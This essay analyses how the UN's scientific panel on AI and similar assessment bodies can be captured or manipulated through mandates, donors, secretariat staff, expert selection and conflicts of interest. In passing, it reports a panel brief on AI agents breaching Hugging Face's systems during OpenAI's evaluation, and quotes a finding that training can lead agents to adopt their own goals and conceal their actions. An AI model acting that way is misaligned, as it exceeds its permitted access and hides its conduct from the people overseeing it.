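# How an open international body for assessing AI can resist capture and coordinated manipulation

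## What an AI assessment body does and who would want to bend it

An assessment body reviews existing research and reports what researchers know, dispute and do not yet know. It does not make rules or run its own experiments. Its members read papers, data and test results, debate how much weight to give each, and write a text that governments can treat as a common account of the facts. Governments want such a text when they must act on a technical issue but distrust each other's experts.

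A regulator can forbid a product or fine its maker. A standards body writes technical specifications for companies to follow, and the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint committee that does this for AI. A testing laboratory examines one product at a time and reports how it performed. An assessment body does none of these jobs. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the UN's new panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". Such a body is still a target for manipulation, because a sentence in an accepted assessment can turn up in the reasoning of dozens of governments, while a corrupted regulator affects decisions in one country. Opponents also find that sentence hard to dislodge because it comes with the authority of science.

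The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes how it works. Scientists in working groups on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation write long reports based on the peer-reviewed literature. Each report has a short version for governments, the Summary for Policymakers, which delegates from 195 member states must all approve line by line. The process typically takes five to seven years. Governments can use the findings more easily in policy because they have already agreed to them. Critics say that seeking this agreement has made the IPCC's predictions overly optimistic.

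### The UN panel on AI

Chatham House noted in *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) that "critics and supporters alike" were quick to call the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI an "IPCC for AI", a label that is half right. The UN General Assembly founded the panel in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which also covers the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others. The panel has 40 members, who serve in their personal capacity for three years. The Assembly asked them for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which means they may describe a policy's likely effects but may not tell a government to adopt it. They may also write thematic briefs, shorter papers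 on pressing questions, whenever they see the need. The Assembly limited all of this to the non-military domain.

Governments have less control over this panel than over the IPCC. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI, its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Member states write the IPCC's procedures, but not this panel's. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains how that came about in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted a limited way for governments to guide the panel's administration, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from the big technology companies. Governments could not agree on the operating principles, so they passed a vague resolution and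 left the experts to write their own rules. A year earlier, Pouget and colleagues had advised nearly the opposite. They wanted the UN to produce a slow report with deep government involvement, and a separate body of independent scientists to write a fast technical one.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and released its first text, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July. In between, its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They had to work quickly because the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. A thematic brief followed on 21 September, about AI agents that breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The panel has promised its first comprehensive report for 2027 (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026),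 and the second Dialogue takes place in New York in May of that year.

### Four degrees of openness

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed, among other things, whether AI needs its own IPCC. The participants saw the appeal, but thought that consensus had left the IPCC open to pressure from governments with an interest in low estimates, and that a body for AI would face the same pressure from developers and states. Jackson and colleagues describe the difficulty as shielding such a body from that pressure while keeping "the legitimacy that comes from broad participation". They consider this a political design problem at least as much as a technical one, and leave it unsolved.

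"Broad participation" can mean very different things, and the risks depend on which one a body chooses:

- **Open nomination:** anyone may apply for a seat, or propose somebody, and a small group picks the members.
- **Open review of drafts:** outsiders comment on a text before publication, and the experts decide what to do with the comments.
- **Open submission of evidence:** outsiders send in studies, data or accounts of incidents, and the experts decide what to use.
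- **Open editing or voting:** outsiders change the text themselves, or their votes help to settle what it says.

The number of participants turns directly into power only under open editing or voting. A hundred invented voters add a hundred votes, but a hundred invented reviewers who make the same bad point should carry no more weight than one, provided that the experts read for content.

Up to July 2026 the UN panel had mainly used open nomination, with more than 2,600 people applying for the 40 seats. For later contact with outsiders, the UN General Assembly allowed the panel to "consult informally with external experts" without giving further detail. The panel described its preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation, so most of that consultation was still to come when the members wrote it. The UN held an open call for written submissions in the spring of 2026, but it was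 for the Global Dialogue, as CADE reported in *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opens call for input*. The Dialogue's co-chairs, who are diplomats, write a summary of it, and the panel has undertaken to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account, so a well-placed submission can still reach the experts indirectly.

### Capture and coordinated manipulation

A body is captured when an interested party's lasting influence makes it serve that party instead of its mandate. The idea comes from the study of regulators. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Under their definition, regulation must repeatedly turn away from the public interest and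 towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and worked for it. Friendly contact with companies does not meet that test, nor does a decision they happen to like.

The stricter test also suits an assessment body, which a state can capture as easily as a company can. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the UN panel named its donors without giving amounts or conditions and published no declarations of its members' interests. They add that this is "not evidence of capture", but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether capture has happened.

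In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", which needs neither bribes nor friendships. A party sends an agency so much technical material that only other parties with large budgets can keep up, and everyone else drops out. With AI, withholding information may work even better than flooding. Developers own much of the most current data on what their systems can do, and a company that controls what the experts can read has less need of a seat among them. Pouget and colleagues warned that competition, legal worries and conflicts of interest could influence what the companies choose to share. According to Tucker and colleagues, the preliminary report already relies on such evidence. In it, the panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but then bases its claims about AI capabilities heavily on material from developers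 and people close to them.

Coordinated manipulation is an attempt by people or accounts to change an outcome while hiding their common direction. Ten thousand trade union members who send in the same letter under their own names are not doing this, because their coordination is open and the experts can weigh the letters as one campaign. A company that pays an agency to produce ten thousand letters from seemingly unconnected citizens is astroturfing, which means making paid or directed activity look like spontaneous public support. Capture tends to take years and may break no law, while manipulation can be over in a weekend and concern a single paragraph.

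### Who would try, and what they would want

States have the most ways to influence an assessment body. The General Assembly appoints the UN panel's members, questions its co-chairs up to twice a year, and can decide in 2027 whether the panel continues. But states have different interests. According to estimates cited by the UN Scientific Panel on AI, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Both governments therefore have an industry to protect. A country without one may care more about access to the technology than about catastrophic risk, and may want the report to focus on access. Pouget and colleagues expected countries to disagree in this way about a report's scope. They thought a narrow report on the dangers of advanced AI would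 frustrate countries afraid of missing out, while a broad one might worry Britain and the United States that the dangers were getting too little attention.

Jackson and colleagues write that AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present the risks of their systems conservatively. But developers will not always want to play down risks, because a frightening finding can help their business if it concerns a competitor's systems or models that anyone can download for free.

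Campaigners also have conflicting aims, since some want AI development to stop and others want governments to leave it alone. Most of them argue in the open. They usually have more volunteers but less money than a state or a large company, so they will be most tempted to manipulate a process that counts how many people support each view. The UN's own agencies are a less obvious interested party. According to Oweke, as donor money shrinks, they compete over who is in charge of AI, lobby governments for wider mandates and interpret the rules to suit themselves.

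These motives do not prove that anyone has acted on them, but they help us work out what an attacker would want. One aim would be to change the wording of a finding. The UN Scientific Panel on AI found in its September brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that current training methods "can lead agents to adopt goals of their own" and to conceal what they do. A company that sells agents would benefit a good deal if "can lead" were changed to "have in rare cases led".

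Another aim is to delay the report. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which good evidence about AI may arrive too late to act on. It also cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, when a report comes out a year late, the newest systems can handle tasks three to eight times as long as the systems it describes could. People can cause such a delay without winning any argument if they keep raising points that the experts feel obliged to answer.

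An attacker may also want to keep a topic out altogether, and the best place to do that is the mandate. Member states adopted the military exclusion openly and by consensus, so it is not an example of manipulation, but it shows how much such a clause can exclude. The panel concluded from it that it had to leave out autonomous weapons, and also the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where that concerns the military domain. Choices within the mandate matter too. Tucker and colleagues ask why the preliminary report gives catastrophic risk so much more room than the everyday harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they argue that without a published method for ranking topics, nobody can tell whether the emphasis reflects considered judgement or habit.

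Opponents who fail at all of that can still try to discredit the body, and the 2027 decision on the panel's future gives them a date to work towards. The most damaging material is often true. Four days after the September brief, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it had assessed. This was journalism, not manipulation, but anyone who wants to dismiss the panel's findings can use it. The panel would have been in a better position if it had published every such tie first.

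### The case for openness and the case against it

Forty people cannot know everything that bears on AI, and what they miss is unlikely to be random. The preliminary report describes how machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has rendered smallpox as syphilis and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". Somebody who reads Tigrinya had to notice these errors, and the panel could find them because researchers had published them. A nurse who had seen the same errors in a clinic would have had no formal way to report them to the panel. Pouget and colleagues note that the British-led international report on advanced AI, which began in 2023, also had no mechanism to receive views from the public, and that it had none for using proprietary data.

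Outsiders also find errors. Tucker and colleagues published their point about developers' evidence one week after the preliminary report appeared. If they had seen a draft, the panel could have addressed the point before the text went to governments. An outside reader would also have caught a harmless error in the reference list, which gives the same *Science* paper on flattering chatbots in two consecutive entries.

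The body also needs legitimacy. Pouget and colleagues argue that scientific rigour alone will not make governments accept a finding as a basis for common action, and that people with different perspectives need a real part in the work. Oweke similarly argues that experts who cut themselves off from politics completely risk producing work that policymakers ignore.

But reading and answering comments takes time, and a panel that wrote its report in three months would have struggled with several thousand of them. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also expected a highly participatory process to make consensus harder and to create openings for strategic pressure. Abusing an open process is also getting easier. The UN panel itself found that AI makes it easier to produce and target persuasive content at scale, and people can submit such content as comments.

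A closed body is not necessarily safe either, because an attacker has fewer people to win over and outsiders are less likely to notice. The same workshop participants thought that a small specialised body might struggle to gain trust, or even access to the information it needs. On balance, the arguments for openness are strongest where outsiders supply facts and criticism and the experts must answer on the substance. They are much weaker for open voting on findings, since votes add little to a question of evidence and an attacker can fake them. Open review and submission still expose the experts to the flood of material Wagner describes, so a body that allows them needs a way to keep up.

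### From mandate to final text

A report begins with a mandate, which sets what the experts may examine. It also needs money and a secretariat, the staff who organise the work and often help with drafting. Somebody then chooses the experts, who decide which evidence to admit and how far to trust studies paid for by interested parties. The experts write a draft, and if the body has open expert review, anyone who claims relevant expertise may comment on it.

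From this stage on, the staff have to check whether five hundred comments come from five hundred people. The experts need a way to combine conflicting judgements without letting a few extreme or dishonest answers control the result. If moderators sort the contributions and reject some, their position is also worth capturing. In the IPCC, government delegates then go through the summary sentence by sentence, but the UN panel has no such stage. Throughout the process and after publication, someone has to look for signs of manipulation and decide what to correct. Reviewers late in the process can catch a false sentence and sometimes a missing study, but they cannot restore a topic that the mandate excludes.

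## Mandate, money and secretariat

Governments and UN officials settle an assessment body's mandate, budget and staffing long before anyone debates the wording of a draft. Few outsiders follow those decisions, and an opponent who shapes them in its favor may never need to change the text.

### Topics and the renewal date

In the IPCC, governments help define the questions each report addresses. The UN panel's members have more freedom, because their mandate covers almost every civilian use of AI and does not specify how to choose among topics. Oweke points out that the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs both write the panel's rules and apply them. A group this small can decide quickly, as a yearly report requires, but an interested party also has at most five people to win over. If the panel published the topics proposed to it, with a reason for each refusal, outsiders could at least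 see when it had dropped one.

Governments can still press for topics informally at the co-chairs' regular sessions with member states, which are meant "to hear views", in the words of the UN General Assembly's resolution. The co-chairs need not act on those views, but they know that the same governments will soon discuss the panel's future.

The General Assembly decided that the continuation of the panel's terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" at the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. This is weaker than a sunset clause, under which a body closes unless somebody renews it. The resolution does not cover what happens if the Assembly does nothing. In that case, the panel would probably continue until early 2029, when the members' three-year terms end and governments would have to appoint successors.

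In May 2027 the panel is due to present its annual report, the first comprehensive one, at the second Global Dialogue. The diplomats who chair that meeting also hold consultations among governments that feed into the review. The Assembly session that conducts the review opens in September, so governments will receive the report a few months before they can rewrite the panel's mandate. Even if nobody threatens them, members who want the panel to survive have a reason to go easy on a country whose support they need.

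There is still a good argument for a renewal date, because governments need a way to close a body that a company or donor has captured. Most of the danger comes from the timing. The Assembly could reduce it by agreeing the renewal criteria before the report appears and limiting them to matters such as published methods, declared interests and punctuality. A government that disliked a finding would then have more trouble presenting retaliation as a routine review.

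### Who pays for the UN panel

The Assembly created the panel without giving it new money. It told the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged states, companies, financial institutions and foundations to contribute voluntarily. The resolution required only that contributions be "made public in the interest of full transparency", so an AI developer could become a donor as long as its contribution was disclosed.

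By July 2026 the donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund linked to eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI, its secretariat thanked them for financial and in-kind contributions "without whom the Panel would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". The secretariat named the donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and did not separate cash from help in kind. This may satisfy the letter of the resolution, but it falls short of full transparency.

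Better disclosure would take little work. The secretariat of the UN climate convention, the UNFCCC, publishes a one-page table of gifts to its fund for supplementary activities, with a dollar figure beside each donor's name. UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) shows that Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $12.05 million of the $37 million received by the end of August, about a third, and that four foundations together gave half. Outsiders can't calculate these shares for the AI panel. The Omidyar fund may have paid 5% of the costs or 60%, and the ties between donors and AI companies that Ahmed reported would matter much more if it paid 60%.

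### What one large donor can do

Suppose two assessment bodies each spend $10 million a year. One has five donors who give $2 million each. The other has one donor who gives $4 million and four who give $1.5 million each. Each body has fixed costs of $5 million and a reserve of $5 million. Then the first body loses one of its donors, and the second loses its largest.

| | Five equal donors | One donor pays 40% |
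|---|---|---|
| Yearly income lost | $2 million | $4 million |
| Income left | $8 million | $6 million |
| Left for the experts' work after fixed costs | $3 million instead of $5 million | $1 million instead of $5 million |
| Increase each remaining donor must make to fill the gap | 25% | 67% |
| Time the reserve can cover the gap | 2 years and 6 months | 1 year and 3 months |

If a donor who pays a share *s* of the budget leaves, the others must raise their gifts by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) to make up the loss, so the burden grows faster than the share. A large donor also gains influence without leaving, because the body's managers know how hard it would be to replace and will hesitate to upset it. Having five donors is safer only if they act separately, because five allied governments might all cut their gifts in the same budget crisis.

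The IPCC has been through something close to the second case. According to its accounts in IPCC (2025), the United States gave its trust fund 1.96 million Swiss francs in 2016, 45% of that year's total, and nothing in 2017. By the formula, the other donors had to raise their contributions by 81% to make up the loss. They raised them by 91%, although the accounts counted some pledges for later years in full. The American share was back to 27% by 2024. So a body can survive the loss of a dominant donor if enough governments want it to, but the IPCC had almost thirty years of goodwill to draw on, much more than a panel has in its second year.

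### Gifts, dues and levies

A donor who earmarks a gift decides what it pays for. The IPCC's revised budget for 2025 included about 905,000 francs for an office in Malaysia that supports work on its report on cutting emissions. The money came from gifts earmarked by Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States. This arrangement is not sinister, and it puts staff in a developing country. But donors can use the same method to promote one subject and leave another short of money, without ever commenting on a draft.

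Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to use pooled or ring-fenced money instead, so that no government's support is tied to a particular output. Pooling stops donors from choosing the subject, but they can still withdraw, so the size of contributions, a limit on any one donor's share and a reserve still matter.

Assessed dues, which each member state owes under an agreed scale, look more secure. The UNFCCC's core budget works this way. Governments set it at €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027, with 22% allocated to the United States and 20% to China, whose share was previously 15%, as ThePrint reported. But members can still withhold their dues. When the United States halted its contributions in 2025, Michael Bloomberg announced that his foundation would step in, according to Dawn. This kept the secretariat funded but left a private foundation covering for the largest contributor. Dues based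 on the size of economies have another drawback for an AI body, because the two governments that owed the most would also have the largest AI industries to protect.

A levy makes companies pay by law. The most detailed plan for AI comes from Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, which deals with licensed bodies that would test companies' AI systems. They start with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that was refused a top rating by one agency could go to another. To prevent the same problem in AI testing, Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund administrator that would collect compulsory fees, choose the evaluator and pay for the work. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern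 it, a public body would approve the fees, and auditors would check the accounts every year. Part of the money would be kept in a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and funders could not veto its use.

Most of these parts already exist somewhere. American public companies must pay fees to the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid for the review of their medicines under a 1992 law. Of the examples Kalkar and colleagues list, the Health Effects Institute is the most similar to an assessment body. It studies air pollution with money from both the US government and the motor industry, and its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over what the company removes from its platforms, is a more doubtful model. Meta put $130 million for six years into a trust that it cannot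 revoke, but the board still depends on Meta to top the trust up. Such a trust protects a body from a sudden funding cut, but the donor can still decline to renew its support.

The UN cannot tax companies, so a levy for its panel would need governments, above all those of the United States and China, to collect the money and hand it over. For now, the panel could come closest to this by asking for pooled, multi-year pledges and placing them with an administrator outside the office that runs its secretariat. The evidence for this approach is a handful of case histories, mostly from bodies that inspect companies. The one lesson they share is that whoever pays should not choose who does the work or what it covers.

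### Who the staff answer to

Amandeep Gill, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Digital and Emerging Technologies, coordinates the panel's secretariat through his office (ODET), which has its own policy mandate. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give ODET this role. They wanted to use an existing inter-agency group to draw on UN agencies that work on AI, and to limit the UN to administration and logistics. They wrote the inter-agency group into the resolution but did not exclude ODET.

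According to the July report, ODET supplied the staff for coordination, communications and fundraising. Three people from the United Nations University, the UN's research institution, helped to edit and draft. According to a footnote, these three answer to the panel on content and language, to the university on administrative matters, and to the secretariat on coordination, timelines and sharing what they produce.

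This split protects the drafters from a direct order. If an ODET official wants a softer sentence about AI agents, a drafter can refuse and point to the footnote. It protects them less well from indirect pressure. An official who controls the timetable can allow two days for a difficult passage instead of two weeks. Someone who sees every draft early can warn a government or a donor about its contents. The university still handles the drafters' employment, and a drafter on a short contract may worry about getting the next one. The design leaves room for these pressures, but no one has shown that anybody has applied them.

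The footnote also leaves out nine other people, whom the report lists as rapporteurs, a title usually given to those who record and write up discussions. They came from five parts of the UN system, including three from UNESCO and two each from the International Telecommunication Union and the UN human rights office. UNESCO has its own recommendation on AI ethics to promote. If the rapporteurs wrote any text that reached the report, they needed the same protection as the drafters, and readers needed to know that they had contributed text.

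Tucker and colleagues call for "a clear firewall" between the scientific work of the UN Scientific Panel on AI and its secretariat. They note that the panel cannot build one alone, because doing so depends on member states and the UN Secretariat. The panel's FAQ, which predates their article, describes the secretariat's role as "enabling" and states that it "does not direct the Panel's scientific work". The FAQ also allows for "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", so the staff's role may extend beyond logistics.

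Both positions can be true, since staff can influence a text without directing it. The panel's forty members are busy, meet mostly online and, in Oweke's account, are largely new to UN procedure, so they will rely on whoever knows it. Removing the staff would make that worse. A workable, narrower firewall would move fundraising out of the office that coordinates the report, give the co-chairs a say before anyone dismisses a drafter, and record who sees a draft and when. Moving fundraising seems the most urgent, because an office that competes with other UN agencies for donations has its own reasons to keep the panel's donors happy.

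The IPCC is an imperfect model, because two UN agencies provide its two most senior secretariat posts and a dozen governments support the technical units that assist its authors. But this influence is divided among those agencies and governments, whereas the UN panel depends heavily on one office. The leadership of that office could also soon change. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that António Guterres is stepping down as Secretary-General after ten years. His successor will be able to choose a new Under-Secretary-General in the year of the review.

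### Leaving as a weapon

A participant who cannot change a report can walk out and call it one-sided. Agricultural companies did this to the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD), a review of farming research by about 400 experts that the World Bank and the UN's food agency had launched. Monsanto, Syngenta and BASF pulled out between late 2007 and January 2008, as the drafts neared completion. Their trade association complained that the industry could not get its views into the text, above all on genetically modified crops. *Nature* argued in an editorial that the companies were wrong to leave. The other participants finished the work, and 58 governments approved it in Johannesburg in April 2008. The United States, Canada and Australia withheld full approval.

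The companies' grievance was real if the authors had ignored good evidence, and otherwise it was a convenient excuse. Outsiders could judge this only by comparing the companies' comments with the authors' answers. Publishing both makes a walkout less useful, because the body can keep the evidence of anyone who leaves. Offering concessions to make them stay would teach the next group to threaten to leave.

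When a state leaves an international body, it can withdraw its funding too. Lee, Amiri and Webber (2026) reported that on 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. The order also covered IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity. American envoys had already skipped an IPCC session in China early in 2025, according to AFP's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* (2025). The IPCC replied that no formal withdrawal was necessary, since participation had always been voluntary.

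The US departure hurt the IPCC but did not force it to stop work, because it began 2025 with 17.8 million francs in its trust fund, more than three times its 2024 income. It asked members for larger contributions, cut staff travel and left a junior post empty (IPCC, 2026). The United States also lost some of its say in the text. Its officials used to help review and approve the summary for governments, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. By April, Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) described bigger roles for European countries and China. A member's departure does the most harm when the body depends on that member's money and the member does not care what the text says.

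### Staying and refusing to agree

The IPCC's worst trouble in 2026 came from countries that remained members. Its members began a seventh assessment in July 2023 and still have not agreed when to publish the three main reports. In earlier rounds, they took between seven months and just under two years to agree on the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff. Many governments want all three reports in 2028, in time for the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement that shapes the next national targets. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been the most vocal in asking for the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come later.

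Their case has some merit. Authors and officials in poorer countries have fewer people to review long drafts, and a later cut-off date would let more of their own research into the reports. The IPCC's scientific leaders said they had deliberately overlapped the review periods so that experts could read two drafts together. They later offered more time for review, but that offer also failed. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but also called some of the comments on inclusivity legitimate. The tactic is hard to answer because a government that wants delay can use the same fair argument that other governments make sincerely.

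These countries' power came from their share in a consensus and had little to do with money. The IPCC's accounts from 1989 to mid-2025 list 300,000 francs from Russia, about 27,000 from Kenya, 16,500 from Saudi Arabia and nothing from India, out of a total of 208 million. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that a sixth meeting on the timetable, held in Addis Ababa in October 2026, broke up without a decision. By then the timetable had become tied to the budget, because some countries rejected spending plans that seemed to favour a particular date. The secretariat may not spend even the money it already has without an agreed budget.

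At an online meeting in early December, IPCC members approved a partial budget for 2027, worth $11.7 million according to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called it a "severe compromise". Members put off the timetable again. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief for its *Q&A* (2026) on the talks that fewer than ten African countries had managed to join online, after more than thirty had warned of unreliable power and internet connections. Skea had said earlier that publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later date have probably got it without persuading the others.

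Default rules would take away much of this power. If members cannot agree on a budget, last year's could continue, and if they cannot agree on a date, the experts' own timetable could apply. The UN panel has something like the second rule, because the General Assembly fixed one report a year and no government has to consent to each one. It has nothing like the first rule, and its work depends on donations, which any donor can stop giving.

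## Choosing the experts

The UN panel's reports don't need government approval, so anyone who wants to influence them has good reason to start with the forty people who write them. A member who sincerely believes what an interested party wants the report to find can serve that party's interests for a three-year term without being bribed or instructed.

### From the open call to the vote

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* ran for five weeks, until 31 October 2025. Applicants for the unpaid posts filled in a form and emailed a CV of up to three pages, in English. The criteria were outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. Officials also had to take account of countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to government nominees. More than 2,600 people from over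 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat.

Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and ODET, the office that coordinates the panel's secretariat. Guterres called this an independent review in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. It may well have been independent of governments and companies, but according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI, the same three bodies also supply secretariat staff, so officials were choosing people their own colleagues would work with for three years. These officials may prefer cooperative candidates to difficult ones without noticing it.

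Guterres sent the General Assembly exactly 40 names, and on 12 February 2026 the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, approving it by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote.

The resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation and bars UN employees. Neither limit appeared in the second revised draft. The cap on nationality is a strong defence against any one government, which can get only two seats however many of its citizens it nominates. China, Germany and the United States have two each. But members do not always work in their country of nationality. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that five members from other countries have their main jobs in the United States, four at universities and one at the software company Salesforce. Three of the five are nationals of Senegal,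 Iran and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They may know those countries very well, but they do not depend on employers or funders there.

### Objections to the list

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Her main objection was that AI governance is not a matter for the UN, so a more open procedure would probably not have won her government's vote. Her complaint is still fair, because an outsider cannot tell from the published criteria and totals how many people were shortlisted, who scored them, or how much a government's nomination helped.

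Ukraine's delegate expressed "serious reservations" about one person, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine is at war with Russia and had its own reasons to object, but both posts appear in the UN's own list of members.

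Because the vote covered the whole list, Ukraine could not reject Neznamov without also rejecting the other 39, and it abstained. Voting on the whole list protects experts who have annoyed a large country and keeps delegations from trading votes over individual names. But the Assembly, the last body to look at the candidates, cannot remove one who has a serious conflict of interest.

The UN could hear objections to candidates without giving governments a veto. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, post the names and short biographies of a provisional committee and take public comments, normally for 20 days. The UN could do the same before the Secretary-General settles the list, and ask only about expertise and undeclared interests. Opponents would organise letter campaigns against some candidates, but if a thousand letters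 mentioned the same shareholding, an official would have only one fact to check.

### Members who work for AI companies

Oweke doubts that governments can shield the panel from the big technology companies, because four of its forty members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Judging by the membership list, these appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. The cap of two did not affect any of them, because they work for different companies and come from different countries (Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy). The cap stops one company from filling the panel, but ten companies could still have taken 20 of the 40 seats.

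Counting only big American firms also understates the ties. Román Orús of Spain co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientist. Vukosi Marivate of South Africa co-founded the start-up Lelapa AI, and Jian Wang of China founded Alibaba's cloud business, though he now runs a research laboratory. Founders may have more to gain from a favourable sentence than a salaried researcher at Microsoft, especially if they still hold shares. Without declarations, nobody outside the UN can tell whether they do.

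The unpaid post also favours people with generous employers. In the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio told governments that most members had two or three meetings a week. A large company can easily give a researcher that much time, but a lecturer in Kampala with a full teaching load has to make up the time at night. Modest pay for members from poorer institutions would widen the pool of candidates, and it would cost little compared with the value of their independence.

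After the vote, somebody must still decide who writes which part. Bengio explained that members ranked the panel's seven working groups and chose where they felt best placed to contribute. A developer's employee may feel best placed to write about the systems their employer sells. The panel reduced this danger by opening every group's drafts and meetings to all members. But open meetings only help if other members have time to attend and know enough to object.

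### From "encourages" to "requires"

Governments argued over whether to require candidates to disclose their interests. The opening draft of the UN General Assembly's resolution, from March 2025, said that experts must disclose them fully (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). The second revised draft only "encourages" candidates to do so. The final text "requires" disclosure at nomination and, for those appointed, on an ongoing basis.

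The final wording dropped the weaker draft's reference to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. It instead covers "all conflicts of interest", which could include interests that "may affect impartiality or independence", but a member could argue that it no longer covers ties that only look bad. The UN General Assembly also did not specify who should read the disclosures, what should happen when a reader finds a conflict, or whether the public may see the disclosures.

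The public may not currently see members' declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues want the UN to publish a declaration for every member and to set up a standing committee with rules on recusal, which keeps members out of discussions that touch their own interests. They assign this task to member states and the UN Secretariat, not to the panel. Members have already written the declarations, so publishing them would mainly require removing private details such as home addresses.

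The ties that Ahmed reported in September 2026 were to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and according to the article's headline the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The commentator Peter Kahl gives a more favourable account in *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), writing that the UN assessed members' declarations before nomination and agreed on precautions, including recusal, where necessary. Both accounts can be true, since officials may have known about some of the ties, judged them manageable and dealt with them in private. But then outsiders cannot check who stayed out of which discussion, and readers who learn about a tie from a journalist will wonder whether there are others.

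### One expert in several posts

Kahl focuses mainly on Bengio, who holds an unusual number of posts. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. He also sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act, co-chairs the UN panel, and is on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds AI safety research. The programme is funding a project he leads at LawZero, the non-profit he founded, with a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months. The British government told the House of Lords that the advisory board plays no part in choosing individual grants. According to Kahl, the government's answer did not cover what interests the board's members had declared or whether anyone had stepped aside.

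Kahl argues that each institution checks its own decision and that none has shown it considered how Bengio's posts interact. He makes no accusation against Bengio. For an assessment body, the main danger is double counting. If the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report reach the same conclusion, a government may treat it as two independent findings, although Bengio chaired one and co-chairs the other. Each post can also help an expert get the next. For instance, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page introduces Bengio as a member of a UN advisory board.

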